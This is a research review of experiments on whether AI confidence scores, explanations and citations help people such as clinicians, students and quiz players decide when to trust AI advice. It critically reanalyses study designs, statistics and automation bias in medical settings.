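A user gets the best results by taking either her own answer or the AI's in each confidence band, whichever is more accurate there. If the same cases are hard for both, the AI is more accurate in every band, so the score can't help her beat it. If their errors are unrelated, she should keep her own answer when the score is below 60%, but this raises accuracy by only 2 percentage points. The score helps much more when she is good at cases the AI often gets wrong.

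The table shows only how well she can do by deciding from the score. She might do better by also considering how sure she is of her own answer.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest improvement. If the third column describes the participants, and the scores led them to switch to the AI's answer in an extra fifth of their disagreements where its score was above 80%, their accuracy in each of those bands would rise by a fifth of the gap between the AI's accuracy and theirs. Overall, they would get about half an extra answer right in 40 cases, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. With 36 people seeing scores and 36 not, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more.

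Withholding marital status from the AI was meant to give participants useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but it had no clear effect on how often they followed the AI or how accurate they were. This is probably because marital status added little to the other seven facts. Without it, the AI's accuracy on ordinary test cases fell by only one point, to 83%, so participants could rarely use marital status to tell that the AI was wrong.

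Shared errors can't explain every disappointing result. The 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had useful information that the AI lacked, but they gained nothing on average from its probabilities because they combined those probabilities badly with their own readings.

### Nine people and an explanation

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an explanation of each prediction could replace a score. Nine new participants saw the AI's answer without a score. They also saw a bar chart, calculated with a method from the SHAP family, of how far each fact had pushed the prediction above or below $50,000. The researchers compared them with 18 people from the first experiment who had used the same AI and seen its answers, nine with scores and nine without.

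People who saw the chart switched to the AI's answer about as often whether its confidence was high or low, as did people who saw only its answers. The chart group switched significantly less often than people who saw the scores. Their final accuracy was no higher than that of the other two groups and, if anything, slightly lower.

This is fair evidence that the chart affected reliance less than a score did, but it can't show that the chart had no effect. If the share of disagreements in which a person switches has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people, the difference between the averages of two groups of nine is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so the study could easily miss a useful improvement. The researchers also recruited these nine people separately, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see the chart or a score.

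### Clinicians and low scores

Findings from lay people guessing incomes may not apply to clinicians, who have years of training and reputations to protect. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 professionals involved in breast cancer care to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. About 60% of the participants were radiologists.

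Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes
4. the same, with the suspected tumour's location marked
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked at that location

The researchers called a score high if the AI gave its diagnosis a probability of at least 90%, and low otherwise. They compared both groups of images with those from the second stage, where clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis without a score.

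When the score was low, clinicians trusted the AI less (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less (by 0.19 points) and took longer to make their diagnoses. When the score was high, trust was 0.10 points higher and agreement 0.11 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.169 for trust). The researchers write in their abstract that high scores "substantially increased trust", but their data support only the reaction to low scores.

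Even that reaction may not be due to the number. An AI tends to give lower scores to blurred or ambiguous images, and clinicians would probably be slower and more doubtful with such images even without a score. To separate the effect of the score from that of the image, the researchers would have had to show the same images to some clinicians with scores and to others without. The order of the stages was also fixed, so by the time scores appeared the clinicians had practised on 20 images and might have been getting tired. In two of the three stages with scores, they also saw where the AI had located the tumour.

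Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores made diagnoses slightly less accurate, which they put down to overreliance. The printed figures for this look wrong:

| | Change in accuracy | *p*-value | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | −8.7 points | 0.675 | 20.7 points |
| High score | −1.5 points | 0.020 | 0.6 points |

A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and the *p*-value depends on the estimate divided by its standard error. For trust, agreement and time, the standard errors for low and high scores are almost equal. For accuracy, one is over 30 times the other. Swapping the two *p*-values for accuracy would make the standard errors 3.7 and 3.6 points, so someone probably swapped two entries in the table.

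If the *p*-values were swapped, the significant drop in accuracy came with low scores, and harder images would be enough to explain it. If the changes in accuracy were swapped, clinicians' accuracy fell by 8.7 points with high scores, not 1.5. Until someone checks the original data, the study can't support a conclusion about overreliance in either direction.

The study suggests that a score adds little burden. Clinicians reported no significant increase in mental demand or stress when the probabilities first appeared. Stress rose significantly only at the fourth stage, when the AI also marked the tumour's location.

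### A number that fits the decision

Larger gains appear in dermatology. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them certified dermatologists, to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions. There were seven possible diagnoses, three of them malignant. Participants first answered alone and then saw one of four kinds of help:

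- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses
- the percentage of earlier human participants who had chosen each diagnosis

An accurate score may not help a user if it isn't about the question she has to answer. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when users saw the AI's seven probabilities, but it didn't improve when they saw only the probability of malignancy, although both came from the same neural network. This is likely because "malignant, 84%" doesn't identify which of the three malignant conditions the patient has. The researchers point out that it could still help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy.

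The similar images didn't help either. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on them, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer of them as the test went on.

Participants paid attention to the size of the probabilities. They were more likely to change their diagnosis when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than theirs. When they kept a diagnosis other than the AI's top choice, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. A list of probabilities can support this kind of judgement because it shows the probability the AI gives to the user's own answer, while a single score covers only the top choice.

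The 13-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of showing probabilities, though, because no group saw the AI's top diagnosis without one. The diagnosis alone might have produced much of the improvement. The AI was right on 80.3% of the images in a standard test set, so there is no sign that participants did better than they would have by adopting its first choice.

In the study by Tschandl and colleagues, participants with less than a year of experience changed 26% of their diagnoses, while those with more than ten years changed 15%. The most experienced group gained 13.4 points on cases where they were unsure, but nothing measurable where they were confident. The researchers conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. This advice needs some caution because they inferred confidence from how quickly people answered instead of asking them.

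The researchers then gave 155 participants faulty probabilities. Whenever the AI favoured the right diagnosis, they swapped the figures so that it favoured a random wrong one. A median gain of 9.5 points with the real probabilities became a median loss of 6.3 points, and participants at every level of experience did worse.

Better diagnoses can also lead to better treatment decisions. Eleven dermatologists reconsidered patients they had earlier seen in person, this time with the AI's probabilities and without knowing that the patients were their own. For 7 of 45 benign lesions, they switched from cutting the lesion out to monitoring it, and they didn't choose monitoring for more of the malignant ones. Avoiding unnecessary surgery matters more to a patient than knowing exactly which harmless lesion they have, though the sample was small.

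*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) found a similar pattern with a newer AI called PanDerm. When 41 clinicians used its probabilities for the same kind of seven-way diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The least skilled gained 17 points and the most skilled 6. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so the clinicians using it were about as accurate as PanDerm, but not more accurate.

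### Prostate scans with and without a score

Comparing two studies of prostate cancer diagnosis from MRI scans gives a rough idea of what a score adds for specialists, because only one showed a score. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists each diagnosed 75 patients alone, then saw the AI's verdict (cancer or no cancer) and an outline of any suspicious area before giving a final answer. They were right on 63.2% of patients alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI itself was right on 69.3%.

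The radiologists disagreed with the AI 181 times and switched to its answer 37 times, or in 20% of disagreements. We can calculate the reliance measures described earlier from the published counts. When the radiologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched 29 times out of 109, a RAIR of 27%. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64 times out of 72, an RSR of 89%. The two add up to 116%, so the radiologists could partly tell good advice from bad, but they rejected much of the good advice.

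A month or more later, the same radiologists saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's before starting on a new set of cases. On the 50 patients that appeared both times, their accuracy with the AI was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% before. They also now saw the AI's verdict before giving their own answer, so the summary wasn't the only change. But they clearly couldn't tell which of the AI's verdicts to accept just from knowing that it was better overall. In the survey after the first round, participants suggested adding a probability of malignancy, which might have helped them choose.

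Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, showed readers a score from 1 to 10 together with a map of suspected lesions. Sixty-one readers from 17 countries each assessed 60 patients twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the AI, their AUROC for identifying patients with significant cancer rose from 0.882 to 0.916. Non-experts gained about three times as much as experts. The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.947.

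In both studies, then, specialists ended up about halfway between their own performance and the AI's:

| | Score shown | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | 0.674 | 0.701 | 0.730 | 48% |
| Twilt and colleagues | Yes | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 52% |

The studies used different patients and AIs of very different quality, so comparing them can't show that the score was useless. But the comparison gives no reason to credit the score with the improvement that Twilt and colleagues found.

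Their score also showed how a patient ranked against an earlier sample, not the probability of cancer. Each value from 1 to 10 covered a tenth of the patients in that sample. About a third of the patients in the study had significant cancer, so an AI that ranked them perfectly would have scored all of those patients 7 or above. A score of 6 would then have meant no significant cancer, though a reader could easily take it for a 60% chance. The researchers explained the scale in a written guide and gave readers six practice cases, but they only compared reading with and without the AI, so it's unclear how well the readers understood the scale.

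### Scores from competing systems

A user may also have to choose between the scores of different AIs. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On the questions that tested advice, a team first agreed on its own answer and then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. Different people built the 16 AIs in the tournament, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

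With this help, the teams' accuracy rose from 43% on their first answers to 82% on their final ones, while an AI picked at random from each pair was right 59% of the time. The scores seem to have contributed little to the improvement. A researcher with quiz experience watched the recordings and noted what teams said they were relying on when they changed an answer. The analysis covers 307 changes, excluding those where a team simply adopted an answer both AIs had given. Teams relied on their own knowledge in about 75% of these changes, and 91% of the resulting answers were right. They relied on an explanation in 10%, and 83% of those answers were right. They relied on a score in fewer than 4%, or about 11 cases, and about half of those answers were right.

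Eleven cases are too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy. The researchers separately found that when people and AIs disagreed, the scores were little better than chance at showing whose answer was right. The main problem was comparing AIs that used the scale differently. When a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI gave carbon with a score of 93% and the other gave nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, but would have lost the points if it had trusted the higher score.

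The teams' lack of interest in the scores was therefore fairly sensible, and it doesn't show that people ignore scores that deserve attention. The researchers also didn't vary the scores or the explanations, and teams always saw both. An AI with a high score may have written a more convincing explanation, and players may have considered a score without saying so.

A hospital that uses products from several companies could have the same problem, so it should check their scores on the same local cases.

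### When a score leads to better decisions

People tend to follow an AI's recommendations more readily when its confidence score is high, an effect that is clearest in the income experiment. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how good their own answers would have been.

The less experienced participants in the skin studies probably improved mostly because they more often followed an AI that was more accurate than they were. An instruction to accept the AI's answer could produce the same kind of gain without a score.

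A score can help people do better than the AI if they are more accurate than the AI when the score is low. The pilots may have been, since they could see how the aircraft was responding. Experts who are sure of a diagnosis may be too. But the score must also separate right recommendations from wrong ones in the cases where user and AI disagree. A high AUROC over all cases doesn't guarantee this, because the correct recommendations with high scores may mostly be for easy cases, where the user would have given the same answer.

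A hospital that checks a score on past cases can also test these conditions if staff read the same cases without the AI. For each band of scores, it compares how often the staff and the AI were right, then repeats the comparison for the cases where they disagreed. It should also separate the cases where staff felt sure of their answer from those where they didn't.

The hospital can then tell staff for which bands they should keep their own answer or follow the AI. If the AI is more accurate than staff in every band, even where staff felt sure, the score gives them no good reason to overrule it. They could still catch some of its mistakes, but only with information about the case that neither the score nor their own confidence provides.

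## Adding an explanation to the score

An explanation might supply information about a case that the score leaves out. Few experiments test this by comparing the same score with and without an explanation. Many measure only what an explanation adds to a recommendation without a score.

### The same score with and without an explanation

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than people working with its help. The best-known comparison, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), removed the AI's advantage by using one about as accurate as the participants.

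The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or written reasons for an LSAT answer. People and AI together sometimes did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

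That result is partly out of date. The AI was far weaker than current models, and experts wrote the explanations for the LSAT answers. Language models can now write fluent explanations for any answer in seconds.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested written reasons alongside older kinds of explanation. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, ten of which the AI classified correctly. One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence score. The other groups saw the prediction with a heat map of the regions that influenced it, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with written reasons. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without the AI.

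| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. Written reasons had the largest effect, making the benefit about 56% larger and the harm about 45% larger than with the score alone. They mostly made people follow the AI more and did little to help them tell good advice from bad. The increase in harm was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.035).

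Written reasons still produced the highest accuracy overall, because the AI was right on five photographs out of six. Compared with the score alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would beat the score alone only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

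These written reasons were poorly suited to exposing errors because GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote them to justify whatever a separate diagnostic model had predicted. In one case, the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the reasons described the mole in terms of the standard warning signs, including its asymmetry. The mole partly had these features, so the argument was plausible to a lay person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. A justification written afterwards by another model can be very plausible without being faithful.

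### Did physicians do better without reasons?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians could enter up to three diagnoses, with help from a list of 445 conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the photographs, while the AI was right for about 79%.

Accuracy rose by 25.8 points for physicians who saw the prediction and score, and by 17.7 points for those who saw written reasons. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. The data therefore give no sign that reasons improved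 physicians' accuracy, but they don't establish that reasons reduced it.

The study's other main claim is that physicians resisted wrong advice. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw, and the researchers attribute this to the physicians' medical knowledge. However, the physicians were right on only 11.5% of photographs without help, so their accuracy couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points. The lay participants started at about 70%, so theirs could fall much further.

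The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. It counts people as deferential if they were wrong on every photograph the AI got wrong. For a typical physician, that means two or three photographs. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70–80% chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects how good people are at the task.

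The physicians' more obvious problem was that they relied on the AI too little, and written explanations didn't fix this. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, far below the AI's 79%. The right disease was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they often listed it but ranked it below another one.

Written reasons may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Better self-assessment would be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient. But the group with reasons also had the AI's prediction, so the difference may not be due to the reasons alone.

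### What the average across studies can show

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than 300 effects from experiments on people working with AI. According to Big Medium's summary, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected joint performance.

This is good evidence that not every explanation improves decisions, but weaker evidence that explanations do nothing. In the melanoma experiment, written reasons had clear effects in opposite directions, and an average over all the advice would hide most of them. Averaging over tasks can also hide a difference if explanations help with only some kinds of problem. A hospital choosing a display needs to know what kind of explanation helped, with what kind of case, and whether it helped when the AI was wrong.

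### Highlighted regions and similar cases

Medical imaging software commonly explains a finding by marking part of the image. In 2022, researchers compared this method with showing a similar case. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two X-rays similar.

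When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical films. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, about 19 seconds instead of 23, and accepted it faster whether it was right or wrong.

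Boxes were therefore the better of these two explanations when the advice was right. The experiment can't show that boxes are better than no explanation, because every physician saw one of the two explanations. It also can't show whether the wrong advice misled anyone, because physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Some of them might have missed the rib fracture even without the AI's advice.

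The experiment is even less informative about adding an explanation to a score. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a confidence score between 65% and 94%, so a high score was no more likely than a low one to accompany correct advice. They also made the boxes tighter and the typical films more clear-cut when the score was high, so a physician who took a precise box as a sign of reliable advice was relying on the same random number.

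Showing similar images had mixed results with an actual AI. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The participants did this alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation marked parts of the image and showed the parts of earlier scans that the AI had matched to them. In effect, the explanation was that this fetus looked like others of about 30 weeks.

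The clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average when working alone, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimate every time.

The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six of the ten became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second clinician, whose error grew by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at the predictions. An unconvincing explanation can evidently lead a user to disregard good advice.

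The clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, the researchers could have detected only a very strong predictor. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head, not by judging its general appearance. Since everyone saw the explanations last, practice may account for part of the small gain.

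Explanations that name a recognisable feature have a somewhat better record. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes an AI that looks for the characteristics dermatologists use and diagnoses a melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the characteristics and outlines where it found them. The explanation is faithful in one important respect, since the diagnosis depends on the characteristics listed. Among 116 clinicians, adding the explanation to the diagnosis increased trust and confidence but not accuracy.

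*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* did find a gain from explanations in a later experiment with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The 2.8-point gain is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.013) and is among the clearest results in favour of explanations for specialists. It was also modest and uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The experiment compared explanations with a diagnosis alone, so a good confidence score might have helped as much.

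### Written reasons for an answer

The strongest result in favour of written reasons comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which again used LSAT questions. In this study, 80 university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. One group of 20 saw only its answer. The other three groups of 20 also saw, respectively, its probability for every option, its own written reasons, and the expert-written reasons from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

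| What students saw | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the AI's own reasons were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 25.5 points higher than that of students who saw probabilities, and about four fifths of this advantage came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. Unlike the lay people looking at moles, they did no worse when the AI was wrong, and may have done better.

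The improvement on wrong answers is much less certain than the overall gain. It is based on only four questions, so one badly argued explanation could account for much of it. The paper also reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for the differences in overall accuracy and in recovery from wrong answers. Two outcomes are very unlikely to give identical values, so someone may have copied the figure from one analysis to the other. With 80 decisions per group, a rise from 35% to 47.5% could well be due to chance.

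The probabilities were also a poor guide, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to its wrong answers, leaving the students little reason to doubt one answer more than another. No group saw probabilities and reasons together. The experiment shows that good reasons can work better than a poor score, but it didn't test what reasons would add to a good score.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. The 100 students, again in groups of 20, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right depending on the kind of AI help, with no significant differences. When the AI was wrong, those with written reasons found the right answer 16% of the time and those with probabilities 37.5%, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons, while the probabilities came from a different model, so the groups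 differed in more than the type of help.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people were more confident in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Adding a paragraph of explanation to every recommendation could therefore undo some of the caution that a low score is meant to produce.

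### Reasons for the uncertainty

An AI could explain why it is unsure instead of arguing for its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 lay people. Each person assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as was used to build it. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. One group saw only the verdict and score. A second group also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the uncertainty, such as a conflict between two sources. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

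| | Score only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Adding reasons for the verdict or reasons for the uncertainty did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. The gap in use between right and wrong verdicts, which shows how well people told them apart, was 37 points with the score only, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 39 with reasons for the uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

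The result doesn't rule out that explaining uncertainty can help, because the certainty scores carried no useful information, and even an honest explanation of why such a score is low can't make it informative. The researchers chose claims so that high and low scores were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The scores also didn't make sense as probabilities. The AI called the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", but if there was a 31% chance that the claim was false, it was more likely to be true. The score came from a measure of how spread out the model's output was. People still used verdicts with high scores more often than verdicts with low ones, 63% of the time against 47%.

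People who saw reasons were less likely to read all the evidence (last row of the table), yet they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the others. The reasons may have been a good summary that saved them some work. Or people may have relied on the reasons instead of checking, in which case this did no harm only because the documents were still one click away and most people opened at least one. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10–28% did so.

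### Citations

A citation, unlike a paragraph of reasons, gives the user a source she can read for herself. Chanda and colleagues studied how physicians use such sources. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They marked whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

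Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR and RSR were both about 64%, which suggests that the physicians could partly tell right advice from wrong. Both measures varied greatly with how the physicians had judged the sources:

| | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept own right answer against CORA's wrong one (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

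Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. For example, a passage on treating rosacea may seem to support a recommendation it doesn't contain.

This association could run the other way, because the physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to mark a source as supportive, so her rating may have been a result of her change of mind rather than its cause. Nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment doesn't show that citations increased either kind of reliance. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign good citations, irrelevant citations or no citations to both right and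 wrong answers.

The low RSR may also make the physicians look more gullible than they were. The table covers 219 disagreements in which one side was right. When physicians saw support, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%), so following it was the sensible policy even though it meant losing some right answers. When they saw none, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases (67%).

| Policy in the 219 disagreements | Right answers |
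|---|---|
| What the physicians did | 141 |
| Follow CORA only if a source seems to support it | 146 |
| Always follow CORA | 171 |

CORA was right more often when physicians thought its sources supported its answer. But a lack of perceived support wasn't reason enough to overrule CORA, and physicians lost the most accuracy by rejecting correct answers whose sources didn't convince them. Their final accuracy stayed below CORA's own, which was about 87% based on these counts. This calculation treats all errors alike, though a hospital might care more about patients whose doctor had the right diagnosis and gave it up.

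### When an explanation makes errors cheap to check

The best case for explanations is that some let a user find a mistake with less work than solving the problem herself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this argument and adds that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test when explanations reduce overreliance. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if an AI names an exit and draws its route, a user can quickly check whether the route passes through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had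 no reason to use it.

The idea also shows how a score and an explanation could work together. Suppose a calibrated score is *s*, so the chance of an error is 1 − *s*. A check takes *t* minutes and exposes a share *q* of the errors, and correcting an error is worth *V* minutes of the user's time. On average, checking then gains her

(1 − *s*) × *q* × *V* − *t*

The score determines how likely an error is, and the explanation can change *t* and *q*. If correcting an error is worth an hour, some illustrative values give:

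| Check | Time (*t*) | Errors exposed (*q*) | Worthwhile if score is below | Gain at a score of 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, no explanation | 4.5 minutes | 50% | 85% | 3.9 minutes |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 0.9 minutes | 50% | 97% | 7.5 minutes |
| With an explanation that mostly persuades | 0.9 minutes | 10% | 85% | 0.8 minutes |

The good explanation makes it worthwhile to check nearly all the recommendations, including confident ones that a busy radiologist would otherwise accept. The persuasive explanation takes just as little time, but if she reads it instead of doing her full review, it leaves her and her patients worse off than no explanation would. The formula leaves out the harm of wrongly rejecting good advice. Including it would make a misleading explanation look even worse.

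Several of the results above fit this account. Written reasons helped with LSAT questions, where a reader can test each step of an argument against the text. They didn't help with the visual puzzles, where students had to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. Naming the skin features that dermatologists look for, which are visible in the image, brought a small gain. The fetal scans were less suited to checking, since one sonographer wrote that the marked regions often had no relation to the image.

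When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture on one of the chest X-rays, 64% of physicians who saw a box around it made the diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw another patient's typical fracture. The box narrows the search from two dozen ribs to one spot. For an X-ray that the AI correctly called normal, the figures were 94% and 90%. A box could add much less there because there was no abnormality to mark. Each comparison uses a single X-ray with fewer than 100 readings per group, so the results illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

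How easy an explanation is to check also depends on who checks it. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI against her training, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. A dermatologist can confirm or reject an "irregular border" in seconds, but for someone who has never learned what counts as irregular, the phrase is just another reason to believe the AI.

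Some errors remain hard to check whatever the display shows. A highlighted region can't establish whether a shadow is pneumonia or an old scar. It also doesn't help a radiologist find a lesion the program missed, and could draw attention away from it.

Consistent with this reasoning, the FDA exempts some decision-support software only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. By that standard, a persuasive explanation is of little use unless the clinician can check it against information such as the patient's data, the cited guideline or the validation results. The condition doesn't require proof that clinicians catch more errors when they have this information.

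A hospital can test whether adding an explanation to the score helps staff judge recommendations. It can take past recommendations with confirmed outcomes and oversample the wrong ones, especially those with high scores. It then randomly assigns staff to see each case with either the score alone or the score and the explanation, and measures how many errors they catch, how many correct recommendations they reject, and how long they take. If the explanation only makes staff faster and more likely to accept recommendations, the hospital should leave it out or replace it with the evidence staff need to check the recommendation.

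## Detecting automation bias and finding its causes

The hospital's test counts the wrong recommendations that staff accept, but it doesn't show why they accept them. The cases that point to automation bias are those a radiologist would have got right without the AI, because in those cases she could have seen that the advice was wrong.

### Errors of commission and omission

Programs that read electrocardiograms sometimes report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients who don't have it. This can lead clinicians to make errors of commission (following wrong advice). *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted these wrong readings in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent blood clots.

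Breast screening provides an example of errors of omission (missing what the AI didn't mark). In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a program from Lunit. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the AI (about 10 cancers) and 39% with it (5 or 6). The readers were experienced, with a median of 14 years.

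An eye-tracker recorded that in cases with missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain losing nearly half the cancers, so readers may have looked at some of them and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them. But the averages cover whole cases, so they can't show whether anyone looked at a particular tumour.

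Some errors of omission come from relying sensibly on the program. If a program finds most cancers, the lack of a mark is evidence that a region is harmless. In this test the program missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the lack of a mark was less reassuring than it would be in ordinary screening.

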